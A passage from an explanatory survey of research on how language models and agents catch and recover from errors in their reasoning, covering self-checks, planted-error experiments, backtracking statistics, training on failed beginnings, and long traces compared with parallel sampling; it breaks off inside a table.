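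With numbered steps, the text that remained after the cut had no errors 60% to 80% of the time. With unstructured reasoning, the models tended to pick a passage too late in the text, so the remaining text was error-free only 30% to 45% of the time. The new solution was two to four times as likely to be correct when the remaining text had no errors.

These percentages depend on how the researchers determined the first error. They used three other language models to find it, but the three agreed on the step in only 51% of the structured solutions. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step that any of them had identified. The measure also favors early choices, since a model that always chose the first step would always leave text without errors. The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so a tendency to choose early steps doesn't explain their results.

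In this experiment, the program knew which answers were wrong. Samanta and colleagues also had the models judge that for themselves, with up to nine checks per answer:

| When the program tries a correction | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
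| Most of nine do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns are shares of the answers that were right or wrong at the start. With a single check, the procedure gains more answers than it loses only if more than about 64% of the first answers are wrong. In the candidate-and-check formula, passing this check only about doubles the odds that an answer is right (66.9% divided by 31.7%). Stricter or more lenient voting doesn't solve the problem.

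The models also became worse at recognizing correct answers the longer the procedure continued. Samanta and colleagues got a net gain by returning to the first answer whenever a model called its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or reached the limit on attempts. The procedure relies on an outside program to remove the failed steps, which a model working alone in a trace can't do.

### Doubt supplied from outside

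Some programs prompt a language model for a confidence rating after every step and use it to decide when to backtrack. Theron (2026) tested whether such ratings fall when the model makes a mistake, in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*. Four open-weight models without reasoning training solved math problems and, after each step, rated the likelihood that all their work so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each faulty solution. In an earlier test on 100 faulty solutions, it had found the exact step 85% of the time.

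At the first wrong step, the average rating was still between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. The rating dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared right and wrong steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561, so the ratings were almost useless for telling them apart.

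The models may still have had an internal signal. Zhu and colleagues found that uncertainty about the next token rose where reasoning went wrong, and the value axis also predicted how Qwen3-8B would judge its answer. However, those studies used reasoning models and measured the network's probabilities or states directly. Theron measured doubt through a number the models wrote in the text, and that number hardly changed.

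Next, Theron cut faulty solutions after the first wrong step, replaced the ratings with fixed numbers, and let the models continue. The model solved each of these problems in some attempts but not in others. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer. For the third column, Theron also prompted them to re-examine earlier steps if the rating was below 50%. For the last, Theron left the ratings unchanged but added a sentence beginning with "Wait" to identify the step that contained an error.

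| Model | Rating of 95% | Rating of 10% | Rating of 10% and instruction | Sentence naming the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The first two columns differ only in the rating written after the step, so the models do respond to doubt in the prefix. But no rating raised success to 40%. Only Phi-4 exceeded 40%, when a sentence named the faulty step, and its results come from just 25 faulty solutions.

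Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. The evidence for poor detection is strong, but repair was also weak. Across all the original attempts at these problems, the models succeeded 42% to 61% of the time, so they did better from a fresh start than from a solution whose error someone had pointed out. Part of this gap may arise because harder problems produce more of the faulty solutions.

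Doubt also lowers the success rate when the preceding step is correct. After such a step, a rating of 10% instead of 95% reduced Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%. With the instruction to re-examine, the loss grew to 22.8 percentage points, and Llama backtracked in 91.7% of these continuations even though the step was correct.

Whether a warning is worthwhile therefore depends on how often it is justified. Suppose it gains g percentage points after a wrong step and costs h points after a correct one. If a share π of the warnings is justified, the average change is

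πg − (1 − π)h

This is positive only if π exceeds h / (g + h). For Llama without the extra instruction, g is 10.2 and h is 13.0, so more than 56% of the warnings must be justified. The threshold is 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. The same reasoning applies to "Wait". In Tsui's experiment the word always followed an error, so the 89.3% reduction doesn't show what would happen if a program inserted "Wait" at random points in correct reasoning.

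### The seahorse emoji

Sometimes a model detects every wrong attempt and still can't produce a right one. There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 users noticed that asking a chatbot for one could set off a long series of corrections. A typical reply offers a horse, notes that it is a horse, offers a tropical fish, rejects that too, and continues in the same way.

Theia Vogel examined the problem in a post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* In a passage quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that models may have learned the mistake from the many people who also believe the emoji exists, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that have emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

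*Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a post that credits Brian Huang with the explanation, describes how a model ends up writing the wrong emoji. The network scores each token by comparing its final state with that token's vector, so to write a token it has to produce a state similar to that vector. For the seahorse emoji, the final state combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No token or sequence of tokens matches that combination, so a related emoji, such as a horse or a fish, gets the highest score.

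The model can detect that it has produced a horse only after the wrong emoji is in the prefix. It then rejects the horse, but the next attempt starts from the same combination and fails again. In the candidate-and-check formula, p, the probability that a candidate is correct, is zero, so even a perfect check can only reject every candidate.

Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that a model's repeated failure to write a seahorse emoji is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model "knows what it wants to output but cannot output it". That describes each attempt well, but the series starts with an ordinary factual error, the model's opening claim that a seahorse emoji exists. The model keeps rejecting its latest emoji instead of that claim. Some replies escape the loop when the model finally writes that there is no such emoji.

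## How often reasoning models recover from early errors

To measure how often a model recovers from an error, some researchers plant one in a text and compare the final accuracy with that of an undisturbed run. Others study errors that models make on their own. The results range from almost complete recovery to almost none. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the wrong text looks like and what the researchers compare it with.

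### Small errors in the first 100 tokens

The most favorable results come from Silver and colleagues. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B then altered a detail, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, × to ÷, or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In a second condition, all the models continued from the same altered beginnings, which a different model had written. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

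| Model | GSM8K, no error | Error in own text | Error in other model's text | MATH-500, no error | Error in own text | Error in other model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
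| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, lost about seven points on the word problems and two on the harder ones when the error was in its own text. Command R7B, with 7 billion parameters, lost 77 and 41 points. Of the models tested, only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

All five models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on the harder problems, possibly because those problems have longer solutions. A hundred tokens can cover most of the solution to a simple word problem, so the model has few steps left to detect the error.

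QwQ did far better on the word problems when it continued its own text (66.4%) than when it continued the other model's (24.0%). Silver and colleagues report that QwQ starts its usual self-checking only if the text it continues is in a familiar style. An experiment that plants errors in text the model didn't write can therefore underestimate how well a reasoning model recovers.

The inserted errors, on the other hand, may make recovery look easier than it is. Many of them contradict the problem statement, which is still in the prefix, so the model can find them by checking against it. One model wrote, for example, that the problem gave a discount of 30%, not 50%. Silver and colleagues suggest that a more realistic test would insert wrong tokens to which the model assigns high probability. They could not do this because the services they used did not provide token probabilities.

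R1's near-perfect recovery also weakened on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of GSM8K problems rewritten from templates. Its accuracy there fell from 98.4% to 80.0%, compared with 95% to 90% on the matching original problems. R1 may have memorized some of the public GSM8K answers, although the other models show no such pattern.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the model reached the right answer without mentioning the planted error in 45.3% of continuations, corrected it openly in 26.9%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%. These shares depend on how a judge model classified the continuations. A simpler set of rules had put the share of uncorrected errors at 43.0%, so the change in classification alone raised the measured recovery rate from 57% to 72%.

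### A wrong result after correct working

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took solutions that a model had written after solving an AIME problem correctly, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and began a new reasoning trace with the rest. In a second version, they also changed the result by 1 or 10. One altered geometry solution correctly derives a length of 100/13 but then gives 100 + 13 as 103. The researchers then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

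A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version, but only 28.5% of the time after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

The same researchers built LaBoR, a benchmark in which models continue from a flawed first step. Most models lost only 3.7 to 11.4 points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost none.

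The two experiments use different baselines. The 94.8% is the model's accuracy with a correct solution in its prefix, so the drop to 28.5% shows the effect of replacing a helpful prefix with a misleading one. In LaBoR, the baseline is the model's accuracy from the question alone, which was low. Even Qwen3-235B solved only 47.2% of the problems.

The planted texts also differ. The altered solution looks finished and is correct except for its result, so a model that rechecks the main argument will find nothing wrong with it. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of only 1,120 tokens after the wrong result and 946 after the right one, so it probably rarely solved the problem again.

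LaBoR's first steps are unfinished, each ending just before the model that wrote it would have produced the word "Alternatively" and tried something else. In one example, the text subtracts two lengths that it should add, but then moves on to the idea of using coordinates. In another, one of the two listed mistakes is only an unnecessarily abstract description of the problem. A model can abandon beginnings like these without losing much.

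Liao and colleagues selected the first steps in a way that should have made recovery harder. They generated 667 with the 7-billion-parameter model, then removed those that led directly to a correct answer and those from which either that model or a 14-billion-parameter relative still reached the right answer when it continued. From the remaining 301, they drew one for each of 53 problems. The losses were still moderate, though a loss of 3.7 points amounts to only two of the 53 problems.

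The large drop is therefore weak evidence about errors made while a model is still exploring. It does suggest that models have trouble correcting a wrong result once the surrounding text looks complete.

Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS are further-trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They solved far more LaBoR problems than that model when they started from the question, but they recovered less well from early errors. A flawed first step lowered their accuracy by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original model.

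### Passages that do not help with the problem

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted longer passages in the traces of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks came from mathematics, science and programming. One problem gives the values of a fifth-degree polynomial p at the points 2 to 7 and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. For this problem, the planted passages were as follows:

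| Kind of passage | Content |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Phrases such as "Let me check that", with no information about the problem |
| Irrelevant | An answer to a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A solution for p(6) of a third-degree polynomial |
| Incorrect | An attempt at the right problem that ends with 1/9 |

When first shown these passages and asked whether they were helpful, most models recognized the uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting ones, and the large models were almost perfect on irrelevant ones. But they were poor at recognizing incorrect passages, though much better at solving the same problems from scratch. Noticing that a passage is off topic is therefore a different skill from finding a mistake in it.

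The researchers then placed the passages at the start of the model's own trace. Without them, every model's average accuracy was above 70%. Every kind of passage lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Both incorrect and irrelevant passages sharply reduced accuracy, even though the models had easily recognized the irrelevant ones when asked.

Larger models did not always recover better. When the passage was only the first tenth of an irrelevant text, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Larger models also had no advantage in two other model families.

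Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after such short irrelevant passages and 30 in which it succeeded. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the passage's topic. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the failures, but it checked only details of its current reasoning and missed that it was solving the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it identified the mix-up in the trace. In nine, it returned to the right problem only in the final answer, and the other five were lucky guesses.

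The model probably keeps writing about photosynthesis because the most recent text is about photosynthesis and the original question is far back in the prefix. More text on the same topic is then the most probable continuation. The trace contains no question such as "Is this passage relevant?", which would lead the model to compare the passage with the original problem next.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect passages and full-length misdirecting ones, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Telling the models in the prompt to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

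A model working on a polynomial rarely starts writing about photosynthesis on its own, so the results for irrelevant passages describe an unusual situation. The incorrect passages are more realistic, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote them while trying to solve the problem. But they are complete traces that led to a wrong final answer, so the model being tested has to reject a finished solution, as it does with the altered solutions of Liao and colleagues.

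### Changes of mind after a first answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they find an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what this extra text achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems. A language model marked every place where a trace reached a possible answer. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of those they checked.

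Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

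The 2% is a share of all reflections, so the models may have corrected a larger share of their errors. Most first answers were presumably right, and a model that confirms a right answer several times adds several reflections to the count. If 75% of first answers and 77% of final answers are right, for example, the model has fixed a net two of every 25 wrong answers, or 8%. That rate is still low, but it is four times the share of reflections.

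The method also leaves out everything that happens before the first candidate answer. In the Countdown trace with the target 49, for example, the model rejected several attempts before it reached a solution. Counting only the finished solution as a candidate would make all of this backtracking part of the first try. On harder problems, the first candidate appears later in the trace, so more of the search goes unmeasured. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which fits the idea that much of this reflection is routine checking.

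Kang and colleagues then tested whether training on traces with many reflections teaches models to correct themselves. They cut correct traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, and trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 28 million tokens of each version. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

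The researchers suggest that the longer traces show the model more ways to approach the same problem. The models may also have become better at backtracking before reaching their first answer, since this measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why wrong traces contain more backtracking

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied backtracking throughout the trace. They generated 6,000 traces with Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems, and had the same model score every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. The figures below are based on lines that scored at least 20. A burst is a group of two or more such lines, each starting within 500 words of the previous one.

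| | 2024, correct traces | 2024, wrong traces | 2025, correct traces | 2025, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| First backtracking line, median position in words | about 2,000 | about 3,000 | about 1,700 | about 2,500 |
| Average number of bursts | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

At this threshold, about 95% of the correct traces contained at least one backtracking line, and it came earlier than in wrong traces. Wrong traces had at least about twice as many bursts, and the same pattern appeared in eleven other combinations of model and problem set.

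It is tempting to conclude that bursts of backtracking lead to wrong answers, but hard problems could produce the same figures. A hard problem makes the model fail more often and also makes it change direction more often. Suppose the model attempts an easy and a hard problem 100 times each, and that backtracking has no effect on success:

| Problem | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Bursts in every trace |
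|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Hard | 30 | 70 | 5 |

The 120 correct traces then have an average of (90 × 1 + 30 × 5) / 120 = 2.0 bursts, and the 80 wrong ones have (10 × 1 + 70 × 5) / 80 = 4.5. These averages are close to the measured ones, even though correct and wrong traces for the same problem have the same number of bursts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report averages that pool all the problems of a year, so their averages can't rule out this explanation.

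Comparing traces of the same problem would remove the effect of difficulty, but it wouldn't show whether backtracking causes errors or results from them. A model that has already made an error may backtrack more because its results don't fit together, and suppressing the backtracking could then lower accuracy. To show that backtracking itself does harm, researchers would have to change how much a model backtracks and measure the effect on its accuracy.

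Length also accounts for much of the difference. For the 2024 problems, dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives about 0.33 bursts per thousand words in correct traces and 0.32 in wrong ones. But length doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers also found a difference when they compared traces at the same relative position. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of the lines in correct traces were backtracking lines, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. A gap at the end is to be expected, though, because a correct trace usually ends with the model confirming its answer, while a wrong one may end with the model still searching.

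Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tried to predict failure from the beginning of a trace. At 2,000 words, their rule discarded 21.7% of the traces for the 2024 problems, and 73.5% of the remaining traces were correct, compared with 73.2% without any filter. Early bursts were therefore almost useless for predicting whether the model would fail. A rule applied at 12,000 words raised accuracy to 79.4%, but discarding all traces longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%.

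Liao and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty in a similar comparison. They interrupted the 7-billion-parameter model after the first step of each trace and made it answer immediately. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer of the full trace was 40 percentage points less likely to be right. When they grouped the problems by difficulty, the gap was 43 points for the hardest group and 33 for the easiest. A wrong early answer doesn't always mean the first step contained an error, since the step may only have been too short to contain a solution.

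### Continuing failed traces from different points

A better way to study natural errors is to resample a failed trace from several points. The problem stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain why resampling from one point gives better results than resampling from another.

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed traces from Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME at ten evenly spaced points each and generated 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they show, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The model could therefore still solve the problem at first but lost this ability within a fairly short stretch of text. The sharp drop resembles the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found in much shorter answers.

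The kept text and the continuation together had to fit within the original token limit, so a later cut left less room to finish. This alone could lower the success rate, even if the kept text contained no error.

The token limit in Jeon and colleagues' main experiment seems to have been tight. Qwen3-8B solved the 2024 AIME problems in 35.8% of attempts there, compared with 73.2% in the traces of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi. Many of the failures under the tighter limit were probably traces that ran out of tokens rather than settling on a wrong answer.

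Jeon and colleagues also inserted short texts at the cuts. "Wait", "Hmm", "turtle" and an instruction to try a different way all gave about the same success rate as no insertion, although "Wait" had helped a lot after Tsui's planted errors. The same texts worked considerably better when a program ended the model's turn and presented them as a new message from the user.

The researchers turned this into a correction method. A small network picks where to cut, and the new user message reads "Resolve this concisely." Across four models and six sets of math problems, the method raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. Part of the gain probably comes from making the model finish within the token limit. When the researchers doubled that limit, the method's lead over its best competitor shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

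In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 131 problems that it solved in some attempts but not in others. The model answered correctly 50.3% of the time when it started from the question alone. When it started from the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions, it answered correctly 38.3% of the time, about three quarters of its normal accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the portion of the wrong solution grew longer.

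That is a far smaller loss than in the experiments with finished wrong solutions. Some of the prefixes may not have contained an error yet, and others may have contained one that was easy to abandon. But they came from the model's own failures, so the result is probably closer to what happens in normal use. Models without reasoning training did worse when Theron let them continue right after their first wrong step, though those prefixes always included the error.

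### Training on wrong beginnings

Kim and colleagues measured this decline because they wanted to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the average. If all the attempts succeed, there is nothing to strengthen. For rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of the learning signal grows with the standard deviation

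√(p(1 − p))

where p is the success rate. At p = 0.95 this is 0.22, and at p = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.5. A problem that the model almost always solves therefore teaches it little.

Failure-prefix conditioning takes problems that a model almost always solves and makes them harder by starting the model partway through a wrong solution. Kim and colleagues had the model attempt 7,500 training problems 128 times each and selected the 2,147 problems that it solved in 121 to 127 attempts. For each one, they took a wrong solution and kept just enough of its beginning to bring the model's success rate close to 50% when it continued from there. Training then rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from that point. In a version that needed less compute, they always kept the first half of the wrong solution.

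They tested recovery with beginnings taken from each model's own solutions, 30% of the full length in each case:

| Training | From the question | After a wrong beginning | After a correct beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, no wrong beginnings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong beginnings, adjusted length | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
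| Wrong beginnings, fixed length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

A wrong beginning lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 points. After training on wrong beginnings, the drop was 6.5 points with adjusted lengths and 3.3 with a fixed length. Training on new problems of medium difficulty raised general accuracy by about as much as training on wrong beginnings did, but it increased the drop to 16.9 points. The two further-trained models on LaBoR also became better at solving problems without becoming better at recovering.

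The models trained on wrong beginnings also gained less from correct ones. The difference between a correct and a wrong beginning was 32 points for the original model, and about 19 and 16 points for the two trained on wrong beginnings. This suggests that they partly learned to rely less on any beginning, which helps when it is wrong and hurts when it is correct. If they had only learned to detect errors better, wrong beginnings would have harmed them less, but correct ones would have helped them as much as before.

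The method raised average accuracy on five sets of math problems from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%. When progress stopped, a second round with newly collected failures raised it to 45.0%. These results come from one small model and only from mathematics, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the method also works for larger models.

The result also helps explain why some models recover so poorly. In ordinary training, a model that is already good at a problem rarely makes early errors on it, so it gets little practice recovering from them. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from training, and token-by-token generation doesn't make it inevitable.

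### Leading models and agents

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The two strongest models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, lost the least after an error, but both date from the first half of 2025. No measurement was found of how often the leading models of late 2026 recover from an error within a reasoning trace.

Closed models are harder to test because researchers have to insert text into the trace to plant an error, and providers generally don't allow this. When Liao and colleagues tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they put the flawed first step in the user's message instead. The results did not follow the pattern of the open models, and the researchers attribute the difference to the format. A model may treat such text as part of the question, and Tsui found that models respond differently to errors in a user's message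 than to errors in their own text.

More recent figures cover agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors and found that agents recovered without help from 54.8% of those in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) used a much stricter standard, requiring the agent to undo the damage, finish the task and, where there was a user, report the error. Most agents also had to continue from another model's mistakes. The best of the twelve models, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in only 16% of cases, or 27% when it received repair instructions. Unlike a token in a trace, an action changes something outside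 the text. After writing 112, a model can write 102 and build on that, but an agent that has paid a bill twice has to get the money back. Of the 129 errors in *SecondChance*, 15 were provably impossible to undo with the available tools.

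## When one long trace beats many independent attempts

A program can also deal with a bad early token by starting again. In parallel sampling, it runs the model several times on the same prompt and chooses among the answers. Each attempt starts from the prompt alone, so a token that ruins one attempt doesn't affect the others.

Independent attempts share no information, however. In the Countdown trace for 49, the failed branch stayed in the prefix and could make a second try at 7 × 10 less likely, whereas a new independent attempt is as likely as the first to start with 7 × 10. The weakness of a long trace is that everything the model writes later also depends on its earlier mistakes.

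### Success and cost

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p and a perfect check finds a right answer whenever there is one. The probability that n independent attempts solve the problem is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Best-of-n sampling means choosing the best of n attempts. A model's pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds 99.5% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, at least one of fifty succeeds only 5% of the time, so parallel sampling does little for problems that the model almost never solves.

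One long trace also needs more computation than several short ones with the same total length, because attention compares each new token with all earlier ones. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the cost of writing T tokens as

L × (cT + d × T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the network's vectors and c covers all the other work per token in a layer. For their 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens costs about 1.4 times as much as sixteen attempts of 256 tokens. The real difference is probably larger, since the formula counts the dot products in attention but not the averaging of the values.

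The quadratic term matters less in larger networks. In this small one, it equals the rest of the computation at about 8,700 tokens. In a network eight times as wide with the same proportions, it does so at about 70,000 tokens.

Waiting time and memory access also matter, along with the amount of arithmetic. Independent attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits less. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that most comparisons count only arithmetic operations. Counting memory access as well removes much of the advantage that small models seem to have when they sample many answers or reason at length.

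### Countdown and Sudoku with equal computation

To compare the two methods, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. They ran a depth-first search program on 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles, and it solved 57% of them. One model learned from the full search records, including the failed searches. Another of the same size learned only from the correct solutions extracted from those records.

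They did the same for Sudoku, using hard boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For Sudoku, the search program also applied seven techniques that human players use, and it solved 98% of the puzzles. The Sudoku models had 38 million parameters.

In the test, the model trained on searches wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The model trained on solutions wrote several independent solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. Both methods got the same amount of computation on 200 new puzzles from each game.

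Parallel sampling was more accurate than one long trace on Countdown at every budget, but the long trace was more accurate on Sudoku. In both games, each doubling of the budget raised the accuracy of parallel sampling by about the same amount, while the accuracy of the long trace rose by less each time.

### Why the long trace lost on Countdown

Qin and colleagues found two causes. One is that the model trained on searches copied an inefficient search. They counted how many wrong results each model reached before its first right one. For that model, the count rose and fell with the number of mistakes the search program made on the same puzzle. The model trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts, even on puzzles where the program made many more mistakes.

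The researchers then trained another model on a mixture of 32 search strategies. It did better and came close to the success rate of the searches it learned from, but it still didn't beat parallel sampling.

The other cause is that the model wrote out steps it could have done internally. When the researchers left out one step of each search branch from the training records, the new model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles at full length, compared with 102 for the original. They say the new model solved every puzzle the original had, but it failed on 19 of those 102. The shorter traces brought the model roughly level with parallel sampling, although Qin and colleagues say in their summary that sampling still did better at larger budgets.

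On Countdown, the long trace's accuracy stayed about the same as models grew from 3 to 144 million parameters, while parallel sampling improved. On Sudoku, where the search program solved nearly every puzzle, both methods improved with size. The Countdown result is therefore partly due to the weak search program the models learned to copy. It applies less to reasoning models, which don't learn by copying one fixed search.

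Results from reinforcement learning support this reading. Qin and colleagues trained both Countdown models further on the same puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The model trained on searches then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at full length, more than the program it had learned from. Its search also became less like the program's. Its score was about the same as the other model's with parallel sampling before reinforcement learning.

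The model trained on solutions raised its success rate on a single attempt to about 42%, higher than any hand-written search achieved with so few tokens. But its attempts became so similar that sampling more of them added little. Most of the puzzles it now solved in one attempt were ones it had previously solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

### What the perfect check assumes

The comparison assumes that someone can recognize a right answer with no extra computation. This is reasonable for Countdown and Sudoku, where a short program can check a solution. But the assumption favors parallel sampling, because a model writing one trace has to check its own results and uses tokens on lines such as "7,16 unequal: No Solution".

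When Qin and colleagues replaced the perfect check with a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, parallel sampling on Countdown did about as well as a single attempt. This is partly because a Countdown puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote. Voting works better when every correct solution leads to the same number, as in most math competitions.

Even then, a vote can only find the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts include a right answer 97% of the time, so a perfect checker would almost always find one. With a majority vote, however, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

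### Why reasoning training can reduce coverage

Reinforcement learning made Qin and colleagues' solution model produce more similar attempts. Researchers have seen the same pattern in larger reasoning models, where pass@1 rises but pass@k falls for large k. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and training then makes it always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the others. Its accuracy on a single attempt doubles, but the share of problems it solves at least once in ten attempts falls from 97% to 60%.

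*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to points in the training data where several continuations look equally good and the text gives no reason for the one it takes. In one example, the model has to find x, given that n is 10. Two chains of sums start from n. One runs through l = n + 19 and j = l + 17 to x = j + 2, while the other runs through m, k and h and never reaches x.

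Starting from n requires a choice between m and l, and only l leads to x. The training solutions follow the correct branch without explanation. Starting from x avoids this choice, because x depends only on j, j only on l, and l only on n, which gives x = n + 38 = 48.

The researchers trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on either backward or forward solutions. With backward solutions, coverage quickly became almost perfect and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell. The models also became very confident at the fork, even when they chose the wrong branch.

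Backward solutions might be easier for some other reason, so the researchers also tested forward solutions with a short explanation at each fork. These prevented the loss as well, which is good evidence that the unexplained choice causes it. Reinforcement learning produced the same difference between forward and backward solutions.

A similar experiment used grade-school word problems and always kept half of the training solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. Coverage stayed fairly stable when each problem appeared with both kinds of solution, but fell sharply when each appeared with only one.

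The models could still produce the lost alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the coverage by starting each attempt with a token chosen at random from the eight most probable first tokens. This generally worked better than raising the temperature, which also makes every later token more random.

The first token also affected whether a model backtracked. In distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, "Okay" tended to lead to long traces with backtracking, while "To" tended to lead to short, direct ones. Openings such as "Okay" improved results by up to 60% on sums in unusual number bases, but those such as "To" worked better for questions about capital cities. When the first token was not set in advance, the models often used the wrong style for the task.

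### How much backtracking to include in training

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks in the training traces. The researchers trained three models on these traces and then used reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, in which the model has to infer a rule that changes one row of cells into another. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, in percent:

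| Task | Model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
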